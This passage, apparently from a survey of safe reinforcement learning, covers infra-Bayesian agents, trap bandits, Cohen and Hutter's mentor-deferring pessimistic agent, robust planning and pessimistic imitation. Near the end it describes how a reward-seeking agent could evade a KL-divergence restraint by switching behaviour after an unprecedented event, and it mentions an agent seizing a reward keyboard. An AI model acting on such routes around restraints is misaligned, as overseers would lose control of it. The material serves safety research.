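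Suppose instead that one machine is faulty, and playing it once shuts down the whole casino. The other machine would have paid 6,000 over the 10,000 rounds. All three algorithms in the table will almost certainly play the faulty machine within the first few rounds, because they learn about a machine only by playing it. After that both machines pay nothing, so the agent's regret stops growing. Exp3 therefore still meets its guarantee of 167, although the agent has lost nearly everything it could have earned.

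The guarantee doesn't cover the loss because regret compares the agent's earnings with what each machine would have paid in the rounds that actually took place. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi warn that this comparison is ambiguous when payoffs depend on the agent's earlier choices, since an agent that had always played the same machine might have faced different payoffs. If the agent had never played the faulty machine, the casino would have stayed open, but regret doesn't include the money the agent would then have made.

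## Avoiding a trap whose probability is unknown

A single faulty machine could ruin all the bandit algorithms. An agent that suspects a trap beforehand can avoid it, but it needs a way to weigh the suspicion against the ordinary payoffs. An averaging agent does this by assigning the trap a probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, lets the agent leave that probability unspecified and guard against the worst case, while still averaging over everything to which it can assign a probability.

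### When the true world is in no hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel began with a more general problem than traps. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a way to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. This is almost never true for an agent in the physical world, because the world contains the agent itself, along with people and machines that may be more complicated than the agent. No model that fits inside the agent can therefore describe the world exactly.

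This failure can harm an agent's actions more than its predictions. Like the forecaster of bits, an agent that averages over its hypotheses predicts nearly as well as the best of them, even if all of them are wrong. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that choices have no such guarantee. AIXI is an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments, and the existing proofs that it acts well all assume realizability.

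Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 20 percent of the time or that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. After a thousand tosses, the agent is practically certain that the figure is 70 percent, because that hypothesis fits the tosses better than the other. It will then pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, though the ticket is worth only 0.5, and it will keep buying such tickets however much it loses.

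In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa (their forum names) propose a more modest aim. The agent can't learn the whole environment, but it may be able to learn some simple properties of it, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0. It should do well whenever the environment has a property that it can learn and exploit, whatever the rest is like.

### Hypotheses with gaps

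An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit is 0 contains every distribution over sequences with that property, so it assigns no particular probabilities to the other bits. Under a given hypothesis, the agent values an act by its lower expectation, the smallest expected payoff over the distributions in the set. This is the maximin rule that bettors used on Ellsberg's urn, but an infra-Bayesian agent can hold many such hypotheses at once and give each an ordinary prior probability.

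An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. In a classical mixture, it gives each hypothesis a weight and takes the weighted average of their worst cases. In a Knightian mixture, it uses no weights and takes the worst case over all the hypotheses. Suppose the merchant's cargo will cross one of two straits. Storms occur on 10 to 30 percent of days in the first and on 40 to 60 percent in the second.

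| Act | Largest expected loss, first strait | Largest expected loss, second strait | Classical mixture, 90% on the first | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (uninsured) | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 6 |
| B (by land) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (insured) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.98 | 4.6 |

The merchant insures the cargo under the classical mixture and sends it by land under the Knightian mixture. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian if every hypothesis contains a single distribution and all the mixtures are classical.

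Diffractor and Vanessa use the worst case because it provides guarantees. If the true environment is in the set, the agent will on average earn at least the lower expectation of its plan, and more if the environment is not adversarial.

### An update that keeps to the plan

Bettors who updated every distribution in Γ separately wanted to abandon their plans after hearing news about the urn. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording two more numbers with each distribution μ: a scale λ, which starts at 1, and an offset b, which starts at 0. The value of a payoff function f is then

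λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b,

and the agent takes the smallest such value over the set. When it observes an event, it deletes the part of μ that the event rules out, without scaling the rest back up to 1. It then adds to b whatever its plan would have earned, on average, in the deleted part. A final step rescales all the values in the same way, which doesn't change the ranking of the agent's options.

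Suppose y of the 60 unknown balls in the urn are yellow. The agent holds the "black or yellow" ticket and learns that the ball isn't yellow. Yellow had a probability of y/90 and would have paid 9, so the offset is y/10. Keeping the ticket adds 9 × (60 − y)/90, for a total of 6 whatever y is. Switching to red adds 3, for a total of 3 + y/10, which falls to 3 if there are no yellow balls. Keeping the ticket has the better worst case, so the agent keeps it, as planned. The possibility that the urn has no black balls no longer leads the agent to switch, because the offset counts the two-thirds chance that the original ticket would have won on yellow in that urn.

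The scale records how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa argue that if one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, an agent shouldn't treat the two alike afterwards. The rod workshop made that mistake when it re-solved its problem after a reading of 4.

The update has some disadvantages. Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent needs to know its payoffs and its plan to update its beliefs. Its later choices also depend on prizes it can no longer win, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein would call honouring a sunk cost. A reader of the 2020 posts asked why an agent should defer to its past self in this way. Kosoy replied that Bayes' rule also ties later beliefs to earlier ones, and that guarantees about learning are stated from the point of view of the agent before it has learned anything.

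### Two arms with known ranges

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their program stores only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new ones. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems.

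The infra-Bayesian agent then faced two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round. Arm 1's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2 and is sure of an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 a round, which happens when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 a round.

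A Bayesian agent needs a prior to choose. Aryal and colleagues used agents that were certain of one corner of the permitted range, and some of these pulled arm 1. But the researchers acknowledge that a uniform prior over the range would favour arm 2, so the experiment shows only that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, which the ranges don't supply.

The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here and would stay with arm 2 even after seeing arm 1 give higher rewards for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues offer a weak defence of this behaviour, that it is the right response to a mechanism that might be luring the agent towards arm 1. Exp3 has a guarantee against such mechanisms and does learn. Over 10,000 rounds, arm 2 is guaranteed to yield at least 4,000 on average, and Exp3's regret is at most 167, so Exp3 would earn at least 3,833. If the chances of a reward were 0.7 for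 arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 throughout, Exp3 would earn at least 6,833, while the infra-Bayesian agent would earn 4,000. The infra-Bayesian agent fails to learn because its designers gave it only one hypothesis, which doesn't connect past rewards with future ones.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent may also take an open box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy. However, it already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its own policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against.

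### The trap bandit

The most informative experiment adds a trap. Each run starts with a random choice of which of two arms gives a reward of 1 on 70 percent of pulls and which does so on 30 percent. Whether the world is safe or risky is also chosen at random. In a risky world, the better arm is the trap, and each pull of it has a small probability of causing a loss of 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns equal probabilities to the two ways of arranging the arms, but uses a Knightian mixture for whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents differ only in that they assign a prior probability to the world being risky. "Greedy" agents pull the arm with the higher expected payoff, and the others use Thompson Sampling. Regret is measured against an agent that knows which world it is in.

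| Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99% of worlds risky** | | | |
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| Thompson Sampling, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| Thompson Sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| **1% of worlds risky** | | | |
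| Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Thompson Sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

All but one of the regrets for the mostly risky setting are multiples of 9.6, which fits runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then loses an average of 10 to disasters and earns 0.4 more than the other arm in ordinary payoffs, for a net loss of 9.6. The exception, 609.6, is halfway between two multiples, which can happen when the median is taken over an even number of runs. In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trapped arm once, and the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it 63 or 64 times.

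For the infra-Bayesian agent, the worst case is always the risky world, so it behaves as if it were certain of the trap. It looks for the worse arm and stays there. Its first pull is a guess, and if that arm gives a reward of 1, the agent switches, because the reward makes that arm more likely to be the trapped one. In a safe world, it typically pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.4 each time.

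The Bayesian with the wrong prior was 99 percent sure that the world was safe when 99 percent of worlds were risky. A less confident Bayesian would have avoided the trap. A greedy Bayesian that gives a risky world probability r expects 0.7 − 10r from a pull of the better arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better arm whenever r is above 4 percent. A Bayesian that split its probability equally between safe and risky worlds would therefore have behaved like the infra-Bayesian agent. The advantage of the Knightian mixture is that nobody has to supply this probability and risk getting it badly wrong.

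### How likely the trap must be

Median regrets give a rough estimate of when caution is worthwhile. Compared with the greedy Bayesian whose prior is 1 percent, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret that is 600 lower in a risky world and 39.2 higher in a safe one. If r is the fraction of worlds that are risky, these differences balance when 600r = 39.2(1 − r), or r ≈ 0.06, so caution is worthwhile if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. Average regrets would be a better basis for this comparison, and a rough calculation with them gives nearly the same answer. The threshold is higher than 4 percent because the Bayesian learns that the arm is trapped after losing 1,000 and stops pulling it.

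The estimate depends heavily on the length of the game. Over 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian in a risky world would still lose only about 960 on average, because it would make about 100 pulls before the first disaster and then switch. The infra-Bayesian agent in a safe world would lose 0.4 a round, a total of about 4,000. Caution would then do better on average only if more than about 80 percent of worlds were risky. This assumes that the agent can keep playing after its first disaster. If a disaster ended the game, the Bayesian could not use what it had learned.

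The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, a greedy Bayesian would avoid the better arm at any probability of disaster above 0.4 percent. The agent's caution depends on the size of the loss and the set of possible worlds, both of which someone had to choose.

The set could also be wrong, since every risky world in it has the trap on the better arm. If the trap were on the worse arm, the infra-Bayesian agent would choose that arm almost every round, at least until the first disaster. Each pull would yield 10.4 less on average than the better arm. The Bayesian agent that thought the world was safe would mostly avoid the trap by going for the higher payoff.

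Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no lasting state that the agent's actions could change. They also note that its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, as in the safe worlds where the agent never finds out that the better arm is harmless.

### Learning from incomplete hypotheses

Agents whose hypotheses are sets can sometimes avoid linear regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits in which a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. In every round, Nature may pick any distribution from the pulled arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret is the payoff it could have guaranteed if it had known, minus the payoff it receives.

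One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a stable average number of leisure trips, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The city can learn the total number of trips, but it leaves the split to Nature. A bandit algorithm for fixed odds would be unsuitable because the split keeps changing. Algorithms like Exp3 would also be unsuitable, because the lights have infinitely many possible settings and a small change in them might cause a sudden change in behaviour.

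Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about what it can learn and pessimistic about the rest. It picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the list considerably. It then drops the hypotheses that don't fit and repeats the process with the rest. Over N rounds, its regret is of order √N up to logarithmic factors, or log N if the hypotheses are separated by a fixed gap.

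These results require the hypotheses to be equations, such as "the trips to the beach and the cinema add up to this number on average". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses for which regret is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. Each hypothesis is roughly that the average outcome lies on one side of a boundary. For D = 21 the bound is N^0.9, so regret per round falls very slowly. The agent also generally needs to see more than its own reward, for example the traffic on each road.

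*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to tasks with several steps, such as those of a robot working among people. The robot can describe the movement of objects with ordinary probabilities, but it may have only a set of distributions for what the people will do. The paper's agent predicts with a kind of prediction market, an idea partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions stray from it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning and the predictions can't stay wrong for long.

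One more bettor profits if the market's reward prediction is too high. Without this bettor, the market might keep predicting a payoff of 0.9 from an arm that pays 0.8. Both numbers are consistent with the hypothesis that the payoff is at least 0.7, so that hypothesis's bettor would have no reason to bet against the prediction.

The agent then chooses actions that either yield high reward or help it tell the hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much regret a hypothesis can still cause when the agent's actions barely distinguish it from the current predictions. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the hypothesis and the predictions become harder to distinguish, and the predictions are accurate enough, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT)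 over T episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis also exploits friendly environments. When several hypotheses are true at once, the agent's average payoff will approach or exceed the best guarantee among them. Suppose the agent choosing between two arms had "arm 1 pays at least 0.6 on average in every round" among its hypotheses. If that were true, an agent with low regret would eventually earn about 0.6 or more per round, instead of its guaranteed 0.4.

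But these guarantees don't keep an agent out of traps. They assume that payoffs stay within a fixed range and that each episode is a fresh start, so an agent may lose a lot in an early episode and still have low regret in the long run. One of the theory's developers described avoiding traps as largely separate from the problem the theory addresses, in a reply to a researcher who had used pessimism to avoid them.

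### Does every gap become an enemy?

Readers of the 2020 posts worried that an infra-Bayesian agent would treat everything it didn't understand as an opponent. One imagined an agent that knows all of physics except the behaviour of a single particle, and so assumes that the particle is acting against it. If the data from a particle experiment passed through a badly secured computer, the agent might conclude that a hostile superintelligence was now running on the computer, and blow up the laboratory. Another reader remarked that people don't judge their plans by what would happen if they died of a stroke in the next few seconds.

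Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about matters on which none of its hypotheses gives any guidance. It has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them may put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis fits the evidence and plan accordingly.

In a classical mixture, hypotheses on which the agent is doomed whatever it does have no influence on its choice, because they add the same amount to the value of every option. Hypotheses on which an extreme precaution would help are harder to handle. Suppose that burning all its fuel, to keep it from an enemy, is worth 0.2 to the agent in any world, while acting normally is worth 1 in an ordinary world and 0 if the enemy exists. In a classical mixture with a weight of 5 percent on the enemy, acting normally is worth 0.95, so the agent keeps its fuel. In a Knightian mixture, acting normally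 is worth 0, so the agent burns the fuel.

Kosoy's reply works as long as the far-fetched possibilities have small weights, but someone has to supply those weights, which leaves the agent as exposed to a bad prior as a Bayesian. In the trap bandit, the designers protected the infra-Bayesian agent by leaving the probability of the risky world out of its prior. A weight of 1 percent on that world would have made the agent identical to the greedy Bayesian, which lost 609.6.

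The agent also could not easily have learned that the world was safe. The only evidence comes from pulling the better arm, and even a hundred pulls without a disaster would reduce the odds of a trap by a factor of less than three.

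## An agent that asks before doing something new

The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for the trap and could learn about it only by risking it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does have an ordinary prior over possible worlds, which it uses mainly to decide which worlds to guard against. This agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator, and learn from what happens.

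### How the agent chooses

The agent considers a list of world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule and ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds a chosen share β, and ignores the rest. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward in the least favourable of the models it kept.

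Suppose three models remain, and the agent can take a new action or a familiar one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Reward for the new action | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.85, model 1 alone is enough, and the agent tries the new action. If β is 0.95, the agent also needs model 2, which brings the total to 0.97. The worst case for the new action is then 0, so the agent refuses it. An averaging agent would expect 0.81 from the new action and take it.

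A low β doesn't make the agent cautious. If the new action yielded only 0.52 in model 1, an averaging agent would expect 0.47 and refuse. The agent with β = 0.85 would still take it, because it ignores the 10 percent chance of getting nothing.

Unlike the credal sets in the rod workshop and the urn, the set of models shrinks as evidence comes in, because models that predict badly lose weight and drop out. But with β = 0.95, the agent won't try the new action even once to find out what reward it gives, because in model 2 the agent would lose 0.5 by trying it.

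The agent gets the missing evidence from the mentor. At each step, it draws a world-model at random from its posterior, along with a model of the mentor's behavior. It calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world, and asks the mentor to act if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent draws model 1 nine times in ten. Under that model, the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent 0.5, so the agent asks if the margin is below the difference of 0.4. This happens one time in five, so the overall probability of asking is 0.18. If the new action then yields 0.9, that result rules out models 2 and 3, and the agent takes the action without asking from then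 on.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true world and that its mentor-models include the mentor's policy. It follows that, with probability 1, the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run.

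Their main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognise within certain limits on computing time and memory. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is the first to cause the event goes to zero, so almost certainly either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent or even think of it.

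Let μ be the true world-model, with prior weight w. The proof relies on a second model, μ′, that matches μ until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. This second model takes only slightly more computation than μ, so it is also on the agent's list. Let c be the prior weight of μ′ divided by w.

1. Until the event happens, μ and μ′ make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The weight of μ′ stays at c times the weight of μ.
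2. The models that the agent ignores have a total weight below 1 − β. So if μ′ has more weight than that, the agent must keep it.
3. While the agent keeps μ′, any plan that would cause the event now has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks the mentor. In neither case does it cause the event.
4. The agent can therefore cause the event only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c or below at some point.

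True models can lose weight through bad luck, but seldom very much. If μ is true, the reciprocal of its weight behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, because its expected value after the next step equals its present value. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1/k chance of ever multiplying their wealth by k. Here the "wealth" starts at 1/w and would have to reach c/(1 − β), which is cw/(1 − β) times as much. The probability that the agent ever causes the event is therefore at most

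(1 − β)/(cw).

Suppose w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, so that cw is 0.001. To limit the probability of failure to 1 percent, β must be at least 0.99999. With β = 0.9999, the limit is 10 percent, and with β = 0.999, it is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

A value of 0.01 for c is generous. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, that value allows fewer than seven bits to describe the event. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would have a c of about 10⁻³⁰, so 1 − β could be no more than about 10⁻³³. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can raise w by acting alone for a while at the start. This leaves c unchanged, and because w can't exceed 1, it improves the bound at most tenfold in this example. The bound is only an upper limit, so a lower β might be safe in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

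### What the guarantee costs

The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. The argument that stops the agent from causing a new kind of disaster also stops it from being the first to cure a disease, unless the mentor takes the action that counts as new. Some new events are unavoidable, such as the arrival of the thousandth step. If the agent keeps a model in which rewards stop at that step, all its plans have a worst-case value of 0, so it asks the mentor. The rewards then continue, and the agent discards the model.

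Cohen and Hutter regard this indifference to novelty as partly an advantage, because the agent has no reason to pursue unprecedented events as a means to reward. In their informal example, an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent might consider two models, one in which reward is whatever someone types and one in which it is the operator's satisfaction. An agent that averages over the models could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges that plan by the second model, in which it presumably receives little reward.

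The mentor also has to be safe in situations that the agent has created. In the coin example, suppose that an observer is testing whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99 percent sure of a bias. If the agent also acts and the bias is small enough, the observer becomes sure with probability 1. The safety theorem applies to this event too, so when β is close to 1, the toss that finally convinces the observer is almost certainly the mentor's. The theorem only makes it unlikely that the agent takes the last step, and a mentor who is harmless alone might take a harmful last step in a situation the agent has created.

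Nobody could run the full agent with a rich list of models, because computing its posterior is intractable. The theorems about performance and requests also include no time bounds, so the agent might need the mentor for longer than anyone is willing to wait. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, because an early mistake may be permanent. The theorems also assume that the true world is on the list, an assumption that Kosoy and Appel set out to avoid.

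### Robust planning and too much pessimism

Engineers had a simpler form of worst-case planning long before this. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A robust Markov decision process allows a set of possible values for these probabilities, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected total reward over that set is highest.

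*Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* shows that finding this policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It also shows that a special case with convex sets is tractable. The problem is also simpler if the set is rectangular, which here means that Nature can choose the worst probabilities for each state separately. *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes* explains that planning is then equivalent to a game against Nature.

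Cohen and Hutter object that this approach requires roughly accurate probabilities for every state. To get them, someone has to observe the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. Their own agent doesn't need such data, because μ′ is on its list before anyone has seen the event.

Other planners assume the worst about luck as well as about the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) repeats an example by Matthias Heger in which two policies earn almost the same on average, about 311 and 310. The first may earn only 44 in an unlucky run, while the second always earns 310. A planner that assumes the worst luck chooses the second, giving up about 1 on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 266, which seems reasonable.

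The same rule can also paralyse an agent. Heger's learning method keeps the lower of its old estimate for an action and the latest result, so one unlucky outcome lowers the estimate permanently. In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested it in a simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal near a cliff and its moves have partly random effects. He found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. García and Fernández report that the agent didn't reach the goal. Gaskett then tried a compromise, where the agent values its next position by a weighted average of its best and worst actions there. With equal weights, actions worth 10 and −100 give −45. The equally weighted agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it sometimes reached the goal.

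Gaskett's result doesn't apply directly to Cohen and Hutter's agent, which takes ordinary expectations within each model. If a model gives a fall a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent weights the fall by that probability. But with β at 0.99999, the agent would also keep improbable models in which falls are common, and might be almost as reluctant to move.

Pessimism is more clearly useful to an agent that must learn from a fixed set of records and can't experiment. Such an agent tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Pessimism counters this by lowering the agent's estimates, which does no harm when an action is poor but may lead the agent to miss a good one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this tradeoff and studies algorithms whose pessimism can be adjusted from none to complete.

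Experiments with simulated robots suggest that no single level of caution suits every task. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tuned the weight on a penalty for uncertainty separately for each robot, arriving at 0.86 for a humanoid, 0.53 for a four-legged "ant" and 0.34 for a two-legged walker. These weights worked considerably better than any shared weight tested, and about as well as a method that adjusted the weight during training. The robots could fail many times while someone found the right weight, but an agent that faces an irreversible disaster can't tune its caution this way.

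A planner can instead become less cautious as it grows more certain. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example with a bridge that may be safe or dangerous. The agent loses 1 point for sprinting across, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling, and it gains 100 for reaching the other side. It guards against a wide range of probabilities when it is unsure about the bridge and a narrow range when it is nearly certain. It crawls until it is about 98.3 percent confident that the bridge is safe, and then sprints.

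An averaging agent with the same rewards would switch at the same point, because the added caution lowers the value of both actions equally. At that point the averaging agent values each action at 80, while the cautious agent values each at about −16. If the agents could also stay where they are for a reward of 0, only the averaging agent would cross.

### Copying a person without overreaching

A designer may want an agent that just does what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, adapt the pessimistic agent to this purpose. Their imitator keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

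Suppose the imitator keeps two models of a driver. One assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to turning left, turning right and reversing, and the other assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and never reverses. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the driver.

In a toy test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of how the demonstrator chose. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

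Unlike Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent, the imitator has a guarantee for any finite number of steps. If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator. But the limit is weak. Suppose there are two actions, the true demonstrator has a prior weight of 0.1, and the cutoff is low enough that the imitator keeps the true model throughout with 99 percent probability. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is below 100 percent only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is less than 1 in a number with hundreds of thousands of digits. In practice, the theorem gives useful protection only against things the demonstrator would never do. It also assumes that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings.

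### Why an averaging imitator is a weak restraint

Developers of language models already use imitation as a restraint. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the original's, averaged over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A limit of 10 nats still allows the new model to switch to behaviour that the original would show about once in 22,000 times.

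Staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator can't rule this out and assigns a 1 percent probability to the person pressing it. An agent that presses the button 1 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap can make the restraint fail when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. For every model of the demonstrator, there is another that matches it until some simple, unprecedented event and then does whatever earns nearly the highest reward. Past behaviour can't distinguish the two, so if the second model takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator has to give it at least about a millionth as much weight as the first. An agent seeking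 reward can therefore wait for such an event and then switch to the high-reward behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, however safe the demonstrator was.

More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events become rarer extremely slowly. In the pessimistic agent's safety proof, an improbable model that changed after a new event was enough to block an action, whereas a model of the same form in an averaging imitator allows the agent to act.

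To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher. The agent earned more reward for more positive replies from the student, and an empty reply counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the nats it used were at the start, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With a budget of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time.

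GPT-3.5, another language model, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time, and to those of the 10-nat agent 85 percent. The experiment supports part of the argument, namely that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour unlike a person's. It doesn't show a capable agent waiting for a new event in order to seize its reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to do this.

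The proposed solution is to measure the divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. As long as the imitator keeps the true demonstrator among its models, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Sometimes no policy stays within the limit, and the agent has to stop and ask for help. The limit may also prevent the agent from finding very effective strategies that no human would use. When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to approximate such an imitator for a large language model.

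### Versions that a computer can run

Recent methods replace the full posterior with a small collection of models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) draws N world-models at random and plans with the k that predict the lowest value for the action being considered. A smaller k makes the planner more cautious. But the planner can guard against a danger only if at least one of the sampled models predicts it. The warning model in the earlier calculation had a weight of 0.001, so ten random draws would miss it 99 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such collections where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities.

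*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the idea to training language models on human preferences. It trains several models and, for each response, takes the lowest of their reward estimates relative to a reference model. This protects against errors that only some of the models make, but not against errors they all share.

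Another approach keeps the mentor and assumes more about the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves regret bounds for an agent whose mistakes may be permanent. The agent has a measure of how similar situations are, so it can apply the mentor's help in one situation to others like it. But the bound typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. An earlier method by Kosoy needs no such measure, and it reaches optimal reward in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But it requires a Bayesian posterior, which is usually intractable, and its regret bound grows with the number of states.

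Many AI systems have no mentor to ask once they are in use. *Learning to be cautious* (2025) studies this case, where an agent finishes training and then meets unfamiliar situations with no further rewards to learn from. The agent has to learn caution during training, because after deployment it gets no evidence about which new actions are safe.

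## A guardrail that heeds the most cautious plausible theory

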